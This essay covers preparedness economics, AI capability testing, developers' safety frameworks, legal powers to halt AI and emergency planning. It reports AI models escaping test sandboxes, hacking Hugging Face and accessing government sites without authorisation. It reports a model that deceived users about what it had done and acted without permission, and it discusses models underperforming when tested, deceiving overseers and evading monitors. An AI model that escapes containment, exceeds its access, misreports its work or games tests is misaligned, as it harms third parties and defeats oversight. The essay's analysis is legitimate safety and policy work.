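1. Spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million.
3. The extra 1% cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37.
4. Flood defences last longer than four years. Counting savings in later cycles, and allowing for interest and wear, each dollar saved about $15.

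The $7.37 figure is uncertain, since the margin of error on the 0.105% alone puts the saving anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments may already have paid for the best projects. The figure comes from floods, storms and other disasters that recur, so it does not show what a government would save by preparing for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

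Voters rewarded relief spending only when it went directly to individuals. They did not reward spending on shared needs, such as clearing debris, and most preparedness spending is for shared needs. Voters also cannot see the damage that a flood wall prevented, which is another example of the preparedness paradox.

Later research suggests that voters care more about prevention than these election results imply. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports surveys in which large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief and favoured candidates who supported it. Most still did when it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. The paper also finds that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. But the survey respondents were not a random sample, and people in a survey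 can be told what a candidate has spent on prevention, which voters in real elections rarely know.

Both findings can be right if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Relief follows a disaster already in the news, whereas few reporters cover a new drainage scheme. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study of legislators, who typically thought the public cared more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Gilens and colleagues report from the same research that people who learned how much their state spent on preparedness and relief thought it should spend about six times as much on both.

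Publicity might therefore help. The congressman who graded federal agencies on their Year 2000 repairs gave voters and reporters a simple way to follow work they could not see. Publicity is less certain to win support for preparing for an unprecedented catastrophe. Gilens and colleagues asked about weather and disease, which most people have experienced, so their results do not show how much voters would pay to prevent something nobody has seen.

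## Testing AI systems for dangers not yet seen

AI developers test each new model before releasing it to try to detect danger early enough for a staged response. They need tests because they do not choose a model's abilities one by one. They train it on huge amounts of text and on practice tasks, then find out what it has learned. An untested capability is something a model could do that nobody has yet got it to do, often because nobody has tried. Most untested capabilities would be harmless, but a few could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon.

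### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, including dangerous things. Testers usually set tasks that a computer can mark, such as finding a flaw in a program, and count how many the model solves. Developers run most of these tests themselves, but some also let outsiders test their models. The best-known outside tester is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which gave it access to their models. Donations fund its work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and it takes no fees from the companies. It published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

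One of METR's measures, the time horizon, shows how such a test works. Its researchers collect software tasks and estimate how long a skilled person would need for each. They run a model on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 2-hour task, because 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task.

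The method stops working when a model solves nearly every task. If the longest tasks take a person 16 hours and the model solves 95% of them, testers can't tell from the results how long a task would have to be before the model usually failed. They call such a test saturated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own risks, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research were saturated by August 2026.

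Failures are also hard to interpret. If a model fails 300 attempts at a dangerous task, its success rate could still be as high as 1% per attempt, by the rule of three. An attacker running many copies might make 10,000 attempts, and at that rate about 100 would succeed. The 1% limit also assumes that the testers got the model to perform at its best. The model might have succeeded with clearer instructions, better tools, more time or extra training, and it might hold back if it recognises a test. Anyone deciding whether to release a model wants to know the most it could do, but a test in which it succeeds shows only that it can do at least that much.

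### What physicists had

The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could calculate such a maximum, but no accepted theory gives a similar ceiling for AI. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's mistakes in predicting text will decline as they add data and computing power, but they cannot tell from that trend whether the next model will be able to take over a company's network. Particle physicists could also take reassurance from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions for billions of years without disaster. Large AI models have no comparable natural record.

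### The Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had studied the accelerator fears with Bostrom 20 years earlier, called on AI companies to do a calculation like the one before Trinity and work out a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. His own figure was 90%, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a *Guardian* article. He argued that if several companies agreed on a number, governments would have the political will to set worldwide safety rules.

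The idea comes from a paper by Tegmark and three of his students, Engels, Baek and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. They treated it as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to deceive it, and gave both players Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. If O is the overseer's score and D is the deceiver's, the overseer wins with probability:

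P(oversight works) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − O) / 400))

| Deceiver's lead in Elo points | Chance that oversight works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 36% | 64% |
| 200 | 24% | 76% |
| 400 | 9% | 91% |
| 800 | 1% | 99% |

To estimate the scores, Engels and colleagues assumed that a player's rating in each game rises linearly with its general intelligence between two plateaus. On the lower plateau a player is too weak to play the game, and on the upper one more intelligence does not help. They had existing models play four games: a debate, a party game of hidden roles, a hunt for malicious code and a war game. They also calculated the best chain of overseers, in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one. When the final system was 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, the chain succeeded in about 52% of debates and 9% to 14% of the other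 games.

The harder games therefore give a failure rate near 90% at that gap. Applying that rate to a real superintelligence requires assuming that companies would rely on this kind of supervision and have nothing better, and that the straight lines would continue far beyond the models anyone has measured. Nobody knows how large the gap would be, and the table shows that the failure rate depends heavily on it. Inferring a global catastrophe from a lost game is also a large step. An overseer that misses one deception might catch the next, but a system that gets many chances needs to succeed only once. With a 10% chance each time, it would succeed at least once in ten independent tries with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

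Critics who think that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable for policy have a strong case against the 90%, which has the form of a physical calculation but isn't based on a law of physics. But if someone gives the argument only a 1% chance of being right, and counts the risk as zero otherwise, the total risk is still 0.9%. That is 3,000 times the three in a million at which Compton would reportedly have refused to go on. The critics can reply that the 1% is as much a guess as the 90%, and I think they are right that nobody should quote the figure as a measurement. Asking companies for a number still seems worthwhile because, as Neustadt and Fineberg argued after the swine flu programme, two people with different numbers have to explain why they differ.

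An estimate of risk also doesn't commit a company to stopping. If a company announced a 5% chance of losing control of an AI system, the public would learn little about its plans unless the company had announced the percentage at which it would stop.

### From test result to safeguard

AI developers can write safety frameworks without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. It describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, how the developer will tell whether a model has it, and what the developer will do if so. According to METR, eight companies had published safety frameworks by February 2025.

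Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the current version took effect in July 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, since models might then improve faster than people can check them. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the two ways of reaching it. One is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the company's overall pace, and the decision goes through these steps:

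1. Anthropic asks whether it observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate, meaning two years of ordinary progress in one. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest long stretch it achieved without such help.
2. It asks whether AI's part in the research could plausibly account for a substantial share of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
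3. It asks whether the trend, if it continued, would probably speed progress up further.
4. If all three answers are yes, it puts its planned safeguards into effect.

Anthropic's main safeguard, which it calls "eyes on everything", would be to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models pursue the goals it intended, and internal testing that finds more ways round its safeguards than paid outside testers do. It would report its progress and have others review the reports.

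This is more specific than DuPont's promise in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence of harm appeared, but much looser than the Montreal Protocol, which gave percentages and dates. Anthropic calls these measures plans and keeps them separate from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The list does not require Anthropic to train its next model more slowly.

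A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, that guard against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

### How much faster research has to go

Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output, as Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's ability grows with the computing power used to train it and with methods that use computing power more efficiently.

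Suppose computing power and better methods each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If computing power still contributes one, raising the total from two units to four requires better methods to contribute three, triple what they did before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' work, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work.

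Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, but raises it to perhaps ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from their internal models. The company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, so checking the threshold requires measuring the models themselves.

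### Measuring the acceleration

In 2026 Anthropic let METR attempt that measurement. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

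| What METR estimated | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

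The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything confidential, removed most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern if acceleration is the danger. Unlike the people with doubts at Trinity, who could tell only their superiors, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, that a member of the assessment team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose access in future if it criticised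 redactions.

Outside review has already changed what the public knows. In May METR (2026) found that a February report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vague. In August Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up by a factor of less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

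The measurement is too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, thought METR's November figures showed that Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, not because of what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.

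A good reason to let a forecast count is that a benchmark score reflects research already done, just as a falling ozone reading reflected gases released years before. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened. If progress doubles in speed, a company that takes six months to notice has missed a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

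But forecasting what comes next has been difficult. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anyone who relies on a forecast also has to show it to someone. Anthropic has not published which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report.

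The company made its statement in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for selling 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in all. Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. The same filing warns that people at Anthropic might lose sight of some of its own processes and find them hard to control. That warning could deter buyers, which is a reason to doubt that the statement was advertising, even though investors like fast progress. Companies that mislead investors can also be sued, so the rules for selling shares may have led the company to give a warning that the safety framework left to its discretion.

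Anthropic declared the threshold in its policy met before acting on it, and said afterwards that it was still "evaluating the implications". Google DeepMind has two thresholds for AI research and lists both as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Each developer writes its own definitions, so readers cannot tell from these statements which company is further along.

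### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic had dealt more decisively with a danger that it could demonstrate. In April 2026 it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

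Staged release works better against hacking than against most dangers, because a repaired flaw stays repaired when the stronger model comes out. The same test result would be much less useful for a model that could help design a pathogen, since nobody can make the population immune in two months. The head start also lasts only until a competitor releases an equally capable model without restrictions.

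*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, found that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but found no clear practical gain in its ability to find them. The case for the restriction is therefore stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. The restriction still seems sensible to me overall. It cost about two months of sales, and Anthropic could have lifted it at any time if it had been unnecessary, but the company could not have taken back knowledge of a flaw once an attacker had used it.

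Restricting release does nothing about risks inside the developer's own laboratory. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release. Anthropic reported that a Mythos model had escaped a closed test environment during safety testing and emailed a researcher. Three months after the restriction, OpenAI had a more serious escape.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test of their hacking ability got out of their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running them without the safeguards it puts on its public products, because testers have to remove safeguards to see everything a model can do. This makes a capability evaluation hazardous in the same way as growing an unknown microbe. The biologists at Asilomar set the strictest containment for the experiments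 they understood least.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates from OpenAI's own investigation:

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 | The attack reaches its height |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected its data |
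| 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own models did it |
| 21 | OpenAI accepts responsibility in public |

*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did and had already contained it when OpenAI told it where the attack had come from. OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to discover its part in it, including a day spent asking Hugging Face about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

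Restrictions on models also hindered Hugging Face's defense. Its staff first tried a leading American company's model, but the model's safeguards against hacking got in the way, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions. Choosing defenders in advance, as Project Glasswing did, can miss a company that suddenly has to defend itself.

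OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Three researchers spent six days on its premises and read about 1,300 records of the models' actions and reasoning, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. This was much faster and more open than the inquiries into Trinity's fallout, which took decades. But OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The activity that led to the attack had begun in May, so they could not examine for themselves why two months of earlier signs had produced no response.

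OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more tightly from the internet. It monitors more closely which tools its models use, what they do and how they reason, and it has introduced quicker ways to stop an unsafe test. Soon after the incident, it accepted that better controls might slow its research. These changes address the failures it found, but most of the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI itself.

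A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents internally, and METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. They examined the system as it stood up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

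## Powers to stop AI development and plans for an AI emergency

In 2026, most decisions to halt AI systems came from the companies that built them. Governments had few powers written for the purpose, and when the US government wanted to restrict two models, it used export controls. Congress has still not given any official the power to stop a company from training a model on the grounds that it might be dangerous.

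### Companies that stopped themselves

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it tightened its security. It paused some larger runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability.

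Anthropic at first saw no need to do the same. On 14 August it published a 186-page report concluding that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had temporarily paused some advanced training over fears of rogue agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

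OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled that release on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", which doesn't tell outsiders how far short it fell.

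The week before, OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

In making these decisions, OpenAI sacrificed a product that was days or weeks from release and better at finishing difficult tasks than anything it had sold. But it also said it would concentrate on the safety of future models that it expected to be even more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Shelving the model protected OpenAI's users for about seven weeks and did little to slow the technology. Because a company needs nobody else's agreement, it can stop faster than any government, but it can also start again whenever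 it likes.

### An export order as an emergency brake

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed letter", a notice to a single company that it needs a licence, and calls the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone late on the evening of 12 June.

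The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded it after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company restored access the next day (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

This action stopped a leading model faster than any other government action that year, but it was a poor substitute for a safety power. An export licence controls who may use a model, not whether the company may train a stronger one. A developer with mostly American customers could have obeyed the letter and kept its model running. Because the letter was secret, outsiders could not learn what evidence had led to it or what evidence would have ended it sooner.

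### What the laws allow

The clearest public power is Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Act's timetable allowed enforcement to begin in August 2026. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also obliges the makers of the most powerful models to manage "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies which follow the Code must define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. These estimates give officials time to prepare, but a company that never sells a model in Europe can train it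 without asking them.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, is similar. Neither law creates a power to order a shutdown. California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 can still stop a model indirectly, because a company whose framework promises to pause at a threshold must now keep that promise. The weakness is that each company writes its own promise, and a firmer promise exposes it to more punishment.

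| Who | What they can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own training, tests and releases | It can resume whenever it chooses |
| US Commerce Department | Access by foreigners, through export licences | Does not reach training |
| European Commission | A model's availability in the EU | Does not reach models kept off the EU market |
| California and New York | Nothing directly | They enforce promises that companies write |
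| Chinese regulators | Public services that fail an assessment before release | The assessments mostly concern content and ordinary security |

### Proposals for a legal power to stop

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the most direct proposal in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes a supporter who says that no existing law guarantees this ability.

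Under a proposed bipartisan bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a powerful AI model.

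A company at that minimum earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum fine would be roughly 15 times that. A company that earned $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, would lose only a fifth of its income by ignoring the order. A flat fine is weakest against the largest companies, which are the most likely to have the most dangerous models. Tom's Hardware also describes the shutdown power as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

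Moran had already introduced a bill in late June that would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced another bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER AI Act. None of these bills had become law by early December.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools needed to slow development do not yet exist, and the signatories left open when anyone should use them. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown.

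In November, Amodei (2026) turned the call into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. He opposes a general pause but would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people had time to study the new model first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

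The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement between governments called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far it is only a plan for negotiations. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in December.

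China is building a different forum. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). A conference statement issued at the same time called for international mechanisms to manage AI crises.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping the rules that are supposed to restrain it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative *National Review*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

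Critics on the left had made a related complaint about the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Unlike Sacks's objection, which is a reason to reject the plan, these are reasons for someone else to write it.

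Whether a mandatory wait would help Anthropic depends on which companies it binds. Suppose a leading company needs 120 days to build each model and the law adds 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range. If a rival 150 days behind must also wait, both slow down equally and the lead stays the same. If the rival's models are too weak to trigger the wait, it gains 75 days with each generation and catches up after two. So it matters whether "much stronger" means stronger than the company's own last model, which would bind every company, or stronger than anything on the market, which would bind only the leader.

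It is easier to suspect that the other rules serve the companies' own interests. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they favour companies that are already rich. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage with a revenue threshold like the one in the kill-switch bill. DuPont also stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. A company's self-interest is a good reason to check its draft line by line, but a weak reason to let it remain the only party that can stop its AI development.

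The plan has little chance before January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Even then a bill would need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

### Planning for an AI emergency

China has gone furthest in treating AI as something that could cause a national emergency. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need mass monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide for companies that offer generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, then follows the four phases of Chinese emergency law:

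1. Prevention and preparedness
2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

Zhang and colleagues found that China's existing AI rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, and much less with catastrophe. They propose that regulators require safety frameworks like those of Western developers. The proposal fits the first two phases well but adds little to the third, which they acknowledge by comparing their aim to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes.

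Any response has to start with someone reporting the incident. The deadlines differ:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

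These periods start when a company learns of the incident. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own models had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, so a five-day limit would have run out on 25 July, 17 days after the main attack began. A short deadline does not help much if the company's monitoring is slow. The Code encourages early reports by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, much as American law protected companies that shared information about Year 2000 faults.

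Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the gap after the first report is the most neglected. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that developers have concentrated on preventing failures inside their own companies and have hardly planned how they would act together with governments and power grid operators if prevention failed. Each would pay the full cost of being ready while others shared the benefit, so each does too little. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments where players must jointly pay to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapses when they do not know how much is enough, even if they all want to cooperate.

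Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the filings for gaps and conflicts, and would update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

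A registry could have helped in July, when Hugging Face's defenders found that a leading model's safeguards blocked their work. A plan filed earlier could have given them access to a less restricted model from the first day. But companies dislike publishing their triggers because vagueness leaves them room to bargain, and the plans would be useful to attackers. Mengesha suggests restricting access to the filings, but that would give up the public scrutiny that pushed American agencies to finish their Year 2000 repairs.

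Rehearsals are the least developed part of planning for an AI emergency. The international network of government AI testing bodies published a joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025, but its purpose was to test models together, not to practise what ministers would do if one escaped. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it studied had stable arrangements for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises. Most governments have not yet identified the faults in their plans for an AI emergency. Britain's Exercise Cygnus showed that a rehearsal achieves little unless somebody then fixes the faults it exposes.

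### Scoring governments on readiness

The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, took those figures from a readiness assessment it published in November 2026. Its researchers used public documents up to 31 August to grade 24 countries on 22 indicators in six groups: institutions, technical testing, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. The five grades run from S down to D, and the top two mean that a country has relatively stable arrangements on that indicator.

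| Indicator | Share of countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Detecting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Emergency response and review afterwards | About 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how models are deployed | About a fifth |

It is plausible that governments have found it easier to write standards than to control a model or learn from an accident, which matches what happened with pandemic plans. But the grades measure whether arrangements exist on paper, and the published results do not compare the grades with any outcome. The Conference warns against reading them as a ranking.

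A comparison between countries would be hard to make. The assessment cites a count of media reports of AI incidents and hazards, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025 and passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026. The researchers caution that such counts depend on press coverage, so a country with a freer press would look more dangerous. Comparisons using the Global Health Security Index had a similar problem, because countries that tested more people recorded more COVID-19 deaths.

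The sample is also small. With 24 countries, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.40 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The −0.39 that Ledesma and colleagues found for the health index would not be significant in a sample this size. Nearly all the leading developers are also in a few countries, so a country whose government earns top grades could still be harmed by a failure in a laboratory abroad.

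The assessment is more useful for its list of missing parts than for its grades. Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, contributed to it alongside British and European researchers, so readers should check the grades of any country whose companies took part.

### Whether rules must wait for a disaster

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. The United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty, and China will not let outsiders inspect its models. A crisis could break the deadlock by making inaction worse than agreement. Governments would then act quickly, but they would act well only if the institutions, experts and monitoring were already in place.

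Chernobyl is their strongest example. Within five months of the 1986 disaster, governments agreed on conventions for early warning and emergency help. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, already had the experts, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing the equivalent for AI: draft treaties ready for use, hotlines between rivals, and public AI safety institutes with authority to act in a crisis under conditions set in advance.

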